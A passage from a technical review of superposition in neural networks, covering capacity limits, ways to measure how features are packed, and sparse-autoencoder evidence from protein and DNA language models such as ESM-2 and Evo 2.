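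Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, if at most two input features are active. For *k* active features, the construction increases the required width by a factor that includes *k*2^*k*. This term is about 21 million for the roughly 20 active features estimated earlier for a residue, so the construction itself is of no use there. The lower limit also applies to a design that must handle every possible list, whereas a protein model has to handle only the combinations that occur in proteins, many of which follow shared rules.

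Hänni and colleagues (2024) studied how to compute all pairwise ANDs of *d* features. In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives the AND for that pair. With inputs in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √*d* when the number of active features and the error are fixed. This width is less than Adler and Shavit's limit for the same number of ANDs, because the list of ANDs is fixed in advance and the weights don't have to encode an arbitrary order.

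Neither result shows that training finds such a network. Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks already make all pairwise ANDs readable, so a probe that detects contact between two residues in a protein model would be weak evidence that the model uses this feature. The proofs also assume that both inputs are in one vector, which for a contact is true only after attention has copied the partner residue's identity into that vector.

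Attention has a capacity limit of its own. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many relations "item A should attend to item B" a single attention layer can store. For *r* relations among *n* items, the combined length of the keys in all heads has to grow roughly as

(*r*/*m*) log *n*

In a standard transformer this combined length equals the width *m*, so the number of relations a layer can store grows roughly as *m*²/log *n*. When there are more items than dimensions, superposition makes queries partly match the wrong keys, which limits how reliably attention can use stored relations. Splitting the same total key length among more heads reduces this interference. Adler's model is an idealised single layer with exactly one item at each position, but experiments with a full transformer layer showed trends that agreed with it.

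Zhang and colleagues calculated how many parameters a protein model would need to store the couplings between positions. For 20,000 families with an average length of 256, storing couplings for all pairs of positions would take 261 billion parameters. If each position has only four contacts and the model stores each pair once, the total is about 4 billion, close to the roughly 3 billion at which ESM-2 stops improving much. The match could be a coincidence, since a trained network doesn't have to use one parameter per coupling, and shared motifs would reduce the total.

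### The effect on packing

An example shows how the capacity needed is divided between vectors and weights (own calculation). Suppose each of 14,000 families has ten motifs, every residue lies in one of them, and each motif touches three others. A layer then needs features for 140,000 motifs, but only one is active at each residue, so Vompa's formula gives a width of 137 dimensions. Giving each of the 210,000 touching pairs its own direction would take another 421 dimensions, because three pairs are active at each residue.

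Attention could store the pairs in its weights instead. Each pair counts as two relations, since either motif may need information from the other. By Adler's formula, without constant factors, 420,000 relations would take up about three of the 33 layers in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, which has a width of 1,280. The smallest ESM-2, with a width of 320, would need about 49 layers but has six. In Thorstenson's tests on Zhang and colleagues' proteins, the smallest model's precision was 23%, compared with 73% for the larger one. A shortage of room for relations is one plausible reason for this difference, though the constants could change both layer counts and the smaller model is also weaker in other respects.

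Attention should therefore handle most of the dependence between contacting positions. Contacts should also increase superposition indirectly, because linking the right positions requires many rare motif features that are seldom active together. The letters that attention copies from those positions reduce superposition, but by a smaller amount. A residue with four partners gains about four active features in its vector, which increases interference and leaves slightly less room for other features.

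## How packing can be measured and the prediction tested

To test these predictions, researchers have to count the features that a layer stores. To show a packing above 1, they have to find more features than the layer has dimensions and recover each feature with the same stated decoder. Overlapping directions alone do not show that the packing is above 1.

### Recovery scores

A feature's recovery score compares a decoder's error with the error from always predicting the feature's average value:

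*R*²ᵢ = 1 − *E*[(*f*ᵢ − *f̂*ᵢ)²] / Var(*f*ᵢ)

Here *f̂*ᵢ is the decoder's reading of feature *i*. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing the average. Shi and colleagues calculate the score for two independent on/off features stored in opposite directions in one dimension. With a ReLU decoder, the score is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or 0.99 at a density of *p* = 0.01. The best linear decoder scores ½ at any density. A low score from a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to a known label) is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

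Linear scores can be even lower for rare features. Suppose ten on/off features are active at a typical residue, along random directions in a layer of width 1,280. For a feature as rare as "belongs to an active site", the best linear readout scores about 0.1, because small false readings at all the other residues add up to more than the feature's own variance. A threshold at ½ removes nearly all of these false readings and raises the score to almost 1 (own calculation).

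The accuracy threshold also affects the count. For uncorrelated features, the best linear scores add up to at most *m*, so at a threshold of ½ a linear decoder could recover up to two features per dimension. At a threshold of 0.9 the limit is 1.1, and a linear decoder could exceed it only if the features were correlated (own calculation).

A nonlinear decoder can make the feature count too high. Suppose a layer stores ten on/off features along perpendicular directions. The sum of two readings exceeds 1.5 only when both features are active, so a linear map followed by a threshold can also recover all 45 pairwise ANDs. If researchers estimate each AND's direction from the average activations with and without it, that direction will overlap with the directions of its two features. The layer will appear to hold 55 features in ten dimensions, though it stores only ten. To detect this, researchers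 can fit the activations as a sum over all the candidate features at once. The ANDs then get directions of length zero, because they add nothing to the activations beyond their two features (own calculation).

### Effective features

Recovery scores require a list of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid this requirement by using the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares *s*ᵢ that sum to 1. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

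*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ)

If four latents have equal shares, *F* is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2 (own calculation). The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the layer's width. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues tested this measure on 100 toy networks with 20 features and five dimensions. The values they got from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the networks' weights. In another experiment on a network with 64 hidden neurons, *F* stopped rising as the dictionary grew when the penalty on active latents was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. The measure therefore depends less on the number of latents than a simple count does, but it still depends on how researchers train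 the autoencoder.

For proteins, the larger problem is that *F* gives the least weight to rare features, which most need to share dimensions. Suppose a layer of width 1,280 stores 10,000 features whose frequencies follow a power law with a rank exponent of 1, and an autoencoder recovers them all perfectly. *F* is then about 740, and the measure is 0.58 (own calculation). The measure would indicate no superposition, even though the layer has a packing of 7.8.

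Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count. They report 5,600 effective features for the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small text model, in one place and 10,000 in another, which supports this caution. The measure could show whether the middle layers of ESM-2, a protein model, hold more effective features than the first and last layers, if all the autoencoders had the same settings.

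Measures based on variance have a stricter limit. The effective dimension that Hakim and colleagues calculated for protein models cannot exceed the layer's width, however many features the layer stores, so it cannot be used to detect packing above 1.

### The spectrum of the feature directions

If the feature directions are known, the matrix *WW*ᵀ shows how the features divide up the layer, regardless of their order. Ivanov and colleagues use its eigenvalues, each of which is the total squared length of the features along one of the matrix's principal directions. If three features of length 1 point 120° apart in a plane, and two more of length 1 point in opposite directions along a third axis, the eigenvalues are 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis. A feature's share of the dimensions is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue for its direction, so each triangle feature has a share of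 ⅔ and each feature in the pair has ½. If a feature has components along directions with different eigenvalues, the divisor is the average of those eigenvalues, weighted by the feature's squared length along each direction.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and densities from 0.01 to 1. In nearly all of them, the shares added up to about *m*, which is the condition under which the features separate into perpendicular groups according to their theorem. The separation was less clean for the sparsest features. Many protein features have densities far below 0.01, so they lie outside the tested range.

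The spectrum is also the same whether two features point in opposite directions or are merged, meaning they point the same way. Reversing a feature's direction doesn't change *WW*ᵀ, so merged features also have shares of ½ (own calculation). This matters for proteins because the theory predicts that some features of a family merge and others point in opposite directions. For two features of length 1, the overlap in *W*ᵀ*W* is +1 if they are merged and −1 if they are opposite. To calculate overlaps for a trained protein model, researchers would first have to estimate *W*, for example from a sparse autoencoder, and any errors in that estimate would carry over.

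### Testing for sparse combinations

All these methods assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested this assumption with sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions and nonnegative coefficients that reproduce the activations with as few active directions as possible. One of their measures is the average sum of the coefficients divided by the average largest coefficient. It equals 5 if five features are always active at equal strength. A second measure, the normalised loss, adds a penalty for the part of the activations that the directions fail to reproduce.

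On artificial data, both measures rose with the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also distinguished three sparse datasets from three that were not sparse combinations. The token vectors of several text models scored much lower than normally distributed random data, as expected if the vectors are sparse combinations. In four versions of BERT, a text model, every layer appeared sparse, especially the first and last.

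Such a test on ESM-2 could support a premise of superposition but not superposition itself, because a layer with 1,280 perpendicular features, five of them active at a time, would also pass. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because Deng and colleagues warn that sparse data start to look normally distributed when features far outnumber dimensions. The test may therefore fail when packing is heaviest. The earlier estimate of 22 active features per residue is slightly above the range in which the measures follow the true number.

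Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues studied data of this difficult kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, three types reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 of the 3,200 in one case). The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

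When the features' densities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. These data are probably more crowded than a wide protein model's layer. With 20 active features, a typical false reading is about 0.45 at a width of 100 but 0.13 at 1,280 (own calculation). Still, the result suggests that sparse autoencoders can miss many of the rare features that the theory predicts will share dimensions.

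### Evidence that can mislead

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, are common evidence for superposition, but they can occur even when a network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with at least as many dimensions as features. In these networks, random starting weights can make several features begin to align with the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favors sparse activations can keep them there.

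Polysemanticity and superposition can change in opposite directions. Earlier work found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more polysemantic because each feature spreads over several of them. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduced the number of effective features by up to half.

Some neurons only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs which seem to involve different concepts may share a word, and the neuron may respond to that word. Amino acids could cause the same confusion, because a neuron that responds to cysteine would be active at disulfide bonds, many zinc-binding sites and the active sites of some enzymes. Researchers could check for this by comparing the neuron's activity at cysteines with and without each of these roles.

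Readable latents are not enough evidence either, because autoencoders with barely trained directions can also produce them. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a Google text model, while keeping each latent's direction close to its random starting value. In their results, these constrained autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on three tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, 0.69 versus 0.72 for finding known concepts with single latents, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone.

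These directions were not fully random, because the constraint let up to 36% of each direction's squared length change (own calculation). When the team froze the directions completely, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on editing instead of about 0.73. The single-latent test still showed little difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. For protein models, a match between a latent and a Swiss-Prot label would be more convincing if an autoencoder with frozen random directions matched the label less well.

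Autoencoders can also merge features that the model keeps separate. They commonly split one feature among several latents or mix several features in one latent, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes both failures to features that often occur together. According to its theory, the failures depend on how often two features are active together, not on whether they are positively correlated. A protein family's fold and its secretion from the cell could therefore share a latent even if ESM-2 stores them in separate directions, so a shared latent would not confirm the prediction that correlated features merge within families.

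### A toy autoencoder for protein domains

A more direct test would combine real biological data with a network small enough to inspect. The design proposed here replaces the words in Prieto and colleagues' experiment with protein domains. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which of the 10,000 most common domains occur in a protein. Short motifs could be added to the list or tested separately. Since the network receives the features directly, no one has to guess which ones it might store.

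The network is Elhage and colleagues' copying model, and a version without the ReLU shows what linear compression can achieve. The proteins should come evenly from clusters of similar sequences, to match ESM-2's training. Whole clusters should be held out for testing so that near-copies of the training proteins don't inflate the scores.

If a protein contains two of these 10,000 domains on average, the average density *p* is 0.0002. The toy-model formula *m* ≈ *np* log(1/*p*) then gives a width *m* of about 17, up to a constant factor, for storing all the domains (own calculation). The experiment should therefore cover widths from about 8 to 1,024, because a single run at width 1,280 would miss the point at which the network starts dropping features.

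At each width, three measurements are needed:

- The packing is the number of domains with a recovery score of at least 0.9, divided by the width. It should be measured for the network's own ReLU readout and for the best linear decoder.
- The overlaps in *W*ᵀ*W* show whether the recovered domains have separate, merged or opposite directions.
- The benefit of superposition is the reduction in error compared with a model of the same width that stores the most common domains exactly and predicts the average for the rest. If a few domains account for most occurrences, packing can be high while this benefit is small.

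Rare domains require a large test set. A domain with a density of 0.0002 appears in about 20 of 100,000 test proteins, so each missed example lowers its score by 0.05. A test set of a million proteins would have about 200 examples (own calculation). Training should continue until the packing stops changing, and repeating it from several random starts would show how much the packing varies.

### Three controls

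The first control removes correlations between domains but keeps each domain's frequency. The simplest method is to shuffle each domain's column of ones and zeros independently across proteins. This also changes the number of domains per protein. If proteins have two domains on average, about 14% of shuffled proteins would have none. A stricter method is to take one protein with domain A but not B and another with B but not A, then swap the two domains. Repeated swaps remove most correlations while preserving both the frequency of each domain and the number of domains in each protein.

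The second control makes the frequencies equal by using 10,000 independent domains that all have the average density. The appropriate comparison is with the independently shuffled data, which differs from this control only in how unequal the frequencies are. Comparing the control with the original data would mix the effects of frequency and correlation.

The third control varies density. Adding empty proteins would lower every density but leave each pair's co-activation unchanged. In the earlier two-feature calculation without a bias, this would reduce the losses of all three arrangements by the same factor, so the best arrangement would not change. Randomly deleting half of all domain occurrences would halve both density and co-activation. Combining several proteins into one input, as Prieto and colleagues did with 20 lines or paragraphs, would raise density. Ten proteins would give about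 20 active domains, close to the earlier estimate of 22 active features at a residue, and would raise the width given by the formula from 17 to about 124 (own calculation).

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| ReLU packing well above 1, linear packing below 1.1 | The data favor superposition that needs a nonlinear readout |
| Linear packing above 1.1, falling below it after the swaps | Correlated domains share dimensions because they carry some of the same information |
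| ReLU packing rises after the swaps | Correlation in the original data reduced packing, probably through merging |
| ReLU packing rises when frequencies are equal | Unequal frequencies had led the network to drop rare domains |
| ReLU packing hardly changes with density at widths too narrow to store every domain | The toy-model explanation fails for these data |
| ReLU packing stays at or below 1 at widths well above 17, even with equal frequencies | The formula or the training is at fault, since these data match the toy model's assumptions |

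A packing of about 10 at a width of 1,000 would mean only that the network had recovered all 10,000 domains on the list. To estimate the maximum packing, researchers have to extend the list or use widths small enough that the network drops some domains.

The experiment would test whether the statistics of protein domains favor superposition. It would not show whether ESM-2 uses superposition, because ESM-2 predicts amino acids instead of copying a list of domains, and it may have no direction for domains that don't help with that prediction. To study ESM-2 itself, researchers could use the same domain list to fit a readout for each domain to the smallest model's 320-dimensional vectors, then do the same with an untrained copy. If far more than 320 domains were recoverable only after training, the joint fit described earlier could check whether they have their own directions or whether the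 readouts compute them from a smaller set of features.

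## What trained protein and DNA models show

Most of the evidence from trained models comes from comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders with biologists' labels. A latent that matches a label could be one of many features packed into overlapping directions, as the theory predicts. It could also be one of a smaller number of perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, or an artifact of the autoencoder's training.

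### Latents and neurons in the smallest ESM-2

Simon and Zou trained autoencoders for the smallest ESM-2 model on residues from five million proteins, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. Each layer of the model has width 320, and they used 10,240 latents per layer. They compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. Precision is the share of a latent's active residues that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled domains in which the latent is active at least once. They counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5 in both a validation set and a separate test set.

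Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered 143 different labels and the neurons 15. Simon and Zou call this strong evidence for superposition, but most of the gap between 2,548 and 46 comes from the dictionary having 32 latents for every neuron. About 25% of the latents matched a label, compared with 14% of the neurons (own calculation). The share of latents may be lower than 25%, because the paper also says that the labels account for less than 20% of them. The two figures could differ because the paper's method counts pairs of latents and labels, and one latent can match several labels.

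A 320-dimensional space has room to give each of the 143 labels its own perpendicular direction. The matched latents outnumber the dimensions only because each label has about 18 latents on average (own calculation). Whether this result shows packing depends on whether the latents sharing a label are separate features of the model or pieces of a single feature.

The comparison also puts the neurons at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and treated high values as active, so a neuron that marks a feature with low values could not count as a match. They also trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one that best matched the labels on part of the validation set, whereas each layer has only one set of neurons. They did not test other sets of 320 perpendicular directions, such as the principal components. If such a set also matched about 143 labels,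 a rotation would explain the autoencoders' advantage over neurons.

### Shuffled weights

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the resulting activations. None of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot label, so the biological matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. This is evidence that the autoencoder did not produce them from letter patterns alone. The original latents could still be a rotation of features that ESM-2 stored along perpendicular directions, because shuffling would destroy those features too.

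Hundreds of latents in the shuffled model still each matched a single type of amino acid. There are only 20 amino acids, so the autoencoder produced many latents per amino acid in a network that had learned nothing. Some of these latents may respond to an amino acid only in particular surroundings, because the shuffled network still mixes information from different positions. But the result shows that the number of interpretable latents can be far larger than the number of features a model has learned.

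The same happens in a trained protein model. Hou, Liu and Shen (*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, 2025) trained an autoencoder with 40,960 latents on the 1,280-dimensional last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. On average, about 46 latents were active at each residue. Around 400 latents were each active almost only at one amino acid. That is about 20 per amino acid, although the output needs at most 19 directions for all the amino acids together.

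### Broad labels and narrow latents

The theory predicts that a feature as common as "lies in a helix" should have a dimension to itself or share one only with "lies in a strand". Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for such features in several layers of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Their autoencoders had 4,096 latents, of which 64 could be active at each residue. One latent was active at the start of a helix, another only when the helix was buried in the protein, and another only when the helix was long enough. They found no latent for helices in general.

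The limit on active latents could cause this split. With separate latents for "helix" and "buried", a buried helix would use two of the 64 allowed active latents, whereas a single "buried helix" latent would use only one. The autoencoder can therefore replace a common feature with several rarer combinations, even if ESM-2 stores the common feature along one direction. To detect this, researchers could check whether the directions of the helix latents share a large component.

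Models may also need more than one dimension to represent a helix. *Weird features in protein LLMs* compares the vectors at different positions in ESM C and finds a pattern that repeats every seventh residue. A helix completes a turn about every 3.6 residues, so seven residues make roughly two turns. The post argues that this pattern, rather than one linear feature, defines a helix in the model. If so, the vectors may record where a residue lies around the helix, much as the text networks of Prieto and colleagues arranged the months in a circle. It would then be too simple to describe helix and strand as sharing a single dimension.

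Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, measured recall for each residue instead of each domain, which is stricter. In the smallest ESM-2, they found 133 latent-label pairs with precision above 0.8 and 262 with recall above 0.8. The total was 395, so no pair was in both groups (own calculation). A latent with high precision and low recall is narrower than its label, and one with high recall and low precision is broader. But whether a latent looks narrower or broader depends partly on the threshold for counting it as active. Raising that threshold from 0.01 to 1 increased the number of high-precision pairs from 4 to 133 and reduced the number of high-recall pairs from 262 to 61.

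Even when latents match known motifs well, the match is often not one-to-one. Hou and colleagues compared their latents with 270 experimentally verified motifs. They scored each pair by how often a residue inside the motif has a higher activation than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a score above 0.9, 146 latents matched 114 motifs. Of these motifs, 67 matched more than one latent, and 55 of the latents matched more than one motif. One latent matched 17 motifs, all at the end of the chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it probably represents something more general than any of the 17.

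None of these studies compares a latent's density with how much its direction overlaps with those of other latents, so the prediction that rare features share dimensions while common ones do not is untested in trained protein models. Latent densities alone cannot test it. If an autoencoder always has *k* active latents out of *n*, their average density is *k*/*n*. The earlier condition for features to outnumber dimensions was an average density below *k*/*m*, which any dictionary with more latents (*n*) than dimensions (*m*) meets automatically (own calculation).

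### Latents for protein families

Many latents each respond to a single protein family. Adams and colleagues called a latent family-specific if its activation predicted membership in a family from the InterPro database with an F1 score above 0.7. One such latent activates strongly at the central helix of β-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, but only weakly at similar helices in other proteins. Other latents are general, such as one for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Adams and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 represents proteins using both general and family-specific features.

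In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) expanded a model's representations from 480 neurons to about 20,000 latents, according to MIT CSAIL. They then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, compare the latents with known properties of each protein. The latents most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

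These results fit the prediction that models should store many rare family features. They are weaker evidence on whether a family's correlated features merge. A single latent could represent a family's fold, function and location in the cell because either ESM-2 or the autoencoder merged them. Testing proteins that have some of these features but not others would help to separate the two explanations. For example, α-lactalbumin has the lysozyme fold but does not cut cell walls. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

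Hou and colleagues' results for domains are at least consistent with merging. Using a lower threshold of 0.8, they matched 106 latents to 105 of the 400 structural domains they tested. Of the 105 matched domains, 71 (about two thirds) matched exactly one latent, compared with 41% of the matched motifs. However, the different thresholds make this comparison uncertain, and matching a domain to a single latent does not show how many directions the model uses for it.

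Within families, related latents tend to have similar directions. In Simon and Zou's kinase cluster, even latents for different places in the binding site follow this pattern. This seems to contradict the toy model's prediction that the directions for such sites should be opposite when dimensions are scarce.

But a latent may represent both a site and the fact that the protein is a kinase. Suppose the direction of each of two latents is the sum of a shared kinase direction and a perpendicular site direction of the same length. The latents then overlap by ½ if the two site directions are perpendicular to each other, and by 0 if they are opposite (own calculation). The cluster therefore suggests that the site directions are not fully opposite, but researchers would have to subtract the shared kinase direction to see how the model arranges them.

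Another cluster fits the theory better. Its three latents respond to β-barrels (strands rolled into a tube) in proteins that transport nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One latent detects this type of barrel almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also respond to other barrels. The theory predicts that a narrow feature will not point opposite to the broader feature that includes it, and these latents' similar directions are consistent with that.

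A dictionary can even have thousands of latents for a single family. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. They then trained an autoencoder with 10,240 latents on the last layer's 320-dimensional vectors for 100,000 nanobodies. About 1% of the latents, or roughly 100, were active at a time. If these were equally strong features along random directions, a typical false reading would be 0.56, which a threshold at ½ would not remove (own calculation). The active latents are therefore unlikely to be 100 independent features of similar strength. Some may be weak, and others may be correlated parts of the same pattern.

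### How the settings change the latents

Autoencoders trained differently on the same activations can learn different latents. Hou and colleagues trained one version with an extra loss that favors latents with similar activation at nearby residues, and one without it. Both versions had about 46 active latents per residue and similar reconstruction errors. The median matching score for the best latent per motif was 0.88 with the extra loss and 0.80 without it. The extra loss also raised the median correlation between the best single latent and the effect of mutations at each residue, from 0.33 to 0.41.

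The new loss may have helped the autoencoder find features that ESM-2 uses, since many motifs extend over several neighboring residues. But it also favors latents that look like motifs. A better match with biologists' labels therefore does not show which version of the autoencoder is closer to the features ESM-2 uses, and neither does the reconstruction error.

Adams and colleagues found more family-specific latents when they allowed fewer latents to be active and when they made the dictionary larger, so the number found depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. The researchers suggest that family features may be the most useful for reconstruction when only a few latents can be active.

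*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations during training to force latents to be active where a label applies. This can make the latents more useful for finding or controlling a known property, but a match between such a latent and its label is not independent evidence that the model has a separate direction for that property.

An autoencoder can also lose a rare feature with almost no increase in its average reconstruction error, because a rare feature adds little to the total variance. Hou and colleagues found that reconstruction error hardly varied with dictionary size, but predictions of the effects of mutations from the reconstructed vectors varied a lot.

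Language models can describe latents that no database label covers, but their descriptions are hard to use for counting features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder on layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter ESM C. The layer has 2,560 dimensions, and the autoencoder has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at each residue. GPT-5 agents described all the latents and sorted the latents into categories, including 3,096 for structural motifs and 2,984 for binding sites. Each of these two categories has more latents than the layer has dimensions. If every description were accurate and referred to a different feature, packing would be well above 1. But many latents could be versions of the same motif or site, and Korznikov and colleagues' text autoencoders got descriptions almost as good when their directions stayed close to random.

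### Testing the latents by changing them

Simon and Zou found that changing certain latents affects ESM-2's predictions in a biologically sensible way, which would be unlikely if the latents only reflected the autoencoder's training. They tested three latents that are active on the glycines of collagen, a structural protein with a glycine at every third position. When they raised these latents at one glycine and hid the amino acid three positions later, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect spread over several repeats and weakened with distance. Latents that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where they were raised. ESM-2 therefore distinguishes glycine in a collagen-like repeat from glycine in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether the two have perpendicular or overlapping directions.

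Villegas Garcia and Ansuini used latents to generate zinc fingers. They started from random sequences and repeatedly sampled new letters from the smallest ESM-2 while raising the latents that best matched zinc fingers. With two latents raised, 24 of 180 sequences contained a recognisable zinc finger, compared with 3 when only the best latent was raised and none with random latents. The information needed to generate a zinc finger is therefore spread over at least two latents, which could be two features or parts of one.

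Adams and colleagues increased the activation of family-specific latents in the larger model and found that the predicted sequence changed least at positions that evolution has conserved. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* instead examines how mutations change latents. It uses latents that match labels such as "kinase domain" and counts the positions where a mutation reduces a latent's activation below its normal level. Proteins with more such positions lose more function in experiments. The autoencoder was not trained on these experimental results.

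*Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* searches, without an autoencoder, for small sets of ESM-2 weights whose removal harms predictions for one structural category of proteins while leaving predictions for other proteins largely intact. In some cases, removing less than 3% of the weights was enough. Knowledge of different categories is therefore partly separate in the weights, which is compatible with either perpendicular or packed directions in the activations.

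These experiments make it unlikely that the biological patterns are artifacts of the autoencoder, but they do not measure superposition. Increasing a feature's activation would change the model's predictions whether or not the feature's direction was perpendicular to the others.

### Prophages and repeats in Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues' autoencoder for Evo 2 takes its input from layer 26 of the version with about 7 billion parameters, which has a width of 4,096. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) reports that this autoencoder is 8 times the size of the paper's own dictionary of 4,096 latents, so it has about 32,768 latents.

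In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested Brixi and colleagues' latent for prophages, or viral DNA in bacterial genomes, on 80 genomes with 386 verified prophages. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. After they smoothed the signal and removed short or weak regions, the latent averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. Although the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the autoencoder was not, their scores were close, so one latent contains most of the information that the classifier could use.

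In some genomes the latent was active almost only in prophages, while in others it gave a noisy background signal or was active in unrelated places. Interference from other features could cause this background. If prophages are about 40,000 letters long and the genomes have about 4 million, prophages make up about 5% of the letters. An on/off feature with this density has a kurtosis of about 18, so it could share dimensions with others (own calculation). But the latent might also represent something broader than prophages. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the false signals occur where latents with overlapping directions are active, a test that would help identify interference.

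Signals outside the known prophages also need checking before anyone treats them as new biology. Using all the DNA models they compared, Lindsey and colleagues found 305 candidate regions that did not overlap a known prophage. They reviewed these manually and classified 22 as likely prophages and 92 as possible ones. The other 191 were weak or unlikely candidates or other kinds of mobile DNA.

Kalra and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the same layer of Evo 2 to recognise false reports of structural variants, which are insertions or deletions of at least 50 letters. They tried 31 settings, with 2,048 to 32,768 latents and 4 to 128 active at once, and chose 4,096 latents with 64 active to balance performance and efficiency. One latent responded to deletions of Alu, a common repeat in human DNA, and 98.7% of the deletions that activated it overlapped an annotated Alu. Another latent responded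 almost only to variants on the X chromosome.

Kalra and colleagues chose a dictionary with exactly one latent per dimension, so finding clear biological latents does not require more latents than dimensions. This fits the idea that some of the published latents are perpendicular features that a rotation could recover. It does not show that Evo 2 lacks superposition, because they chose the dictionary size for a narrow task on a sample of 5,000 variants. Their training loss also included a penalty that favors perpendicular directions, so the overlaps between these latents would be a poor guide to the overlaps between features in Evo 2.

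The Alu latent is also evidence about importance, because the layer contains enough information to recognise Alu even though the loss gives repeats less weight. The theory predicts a nearly separate direction for a repeat this common, but Kalra and colleagues did not measure how separate Alu's direction is.

Filtering variants with the latents gave lower F1 scores than leaving them unfiltered. Rejecting variants that activated latents associated with false reports scored 91.1%, and the best neural network trained on the latents scored 92.4%, while the variant caller's unfiltered output scored 93.8%. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 95.7% using 15 hand-designed measurements. The comparison is inexact because the latents used only part of the data. It also provides little evidence about superposition, because the hand-designed measurements include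 information about the sequencing reads that Evo 2 does not receive.

### Comparison with linear probes

If superposition hides features from linear readouts, a probe on an autoencoder's latents should sometimes do better than a linear probe on the original activations, because the autoencoder adds a nonlinear step. Adams and colleagues compared the two probes on four tasks in many layers of ESM-2. The probe on the latents was better in most layers at predicting whether a residue is in a helix, a strand or neither. The two performed similarly at predicting a protein's heat stability, its location in the cell and whether hamster cells can produce it.

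The first task uses each residue's own vector, and the other three average the vectors over the protein. This is roughly what we would expect from superposition, because averaging mixes features from many positions. But the probe on the latents also has 4,096 inputs instead of 1,280, and a nonlinear expansion can help a classifier even if the layer has no packed features. A fairer test would compare the latents with the same number of random directions, using the same rule to keep 64 active. Adams and colleagues attribute the advantage to the many latents that respond to helices and strands.

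Murakami and colleagues also found that a linear model predicted nanobody stability about as well from averaged latents as from the original vectors. The expansion from 320 dimensions to 10,240 latents therefore kept the relevant information but did not reveal any that a linear model had missed.

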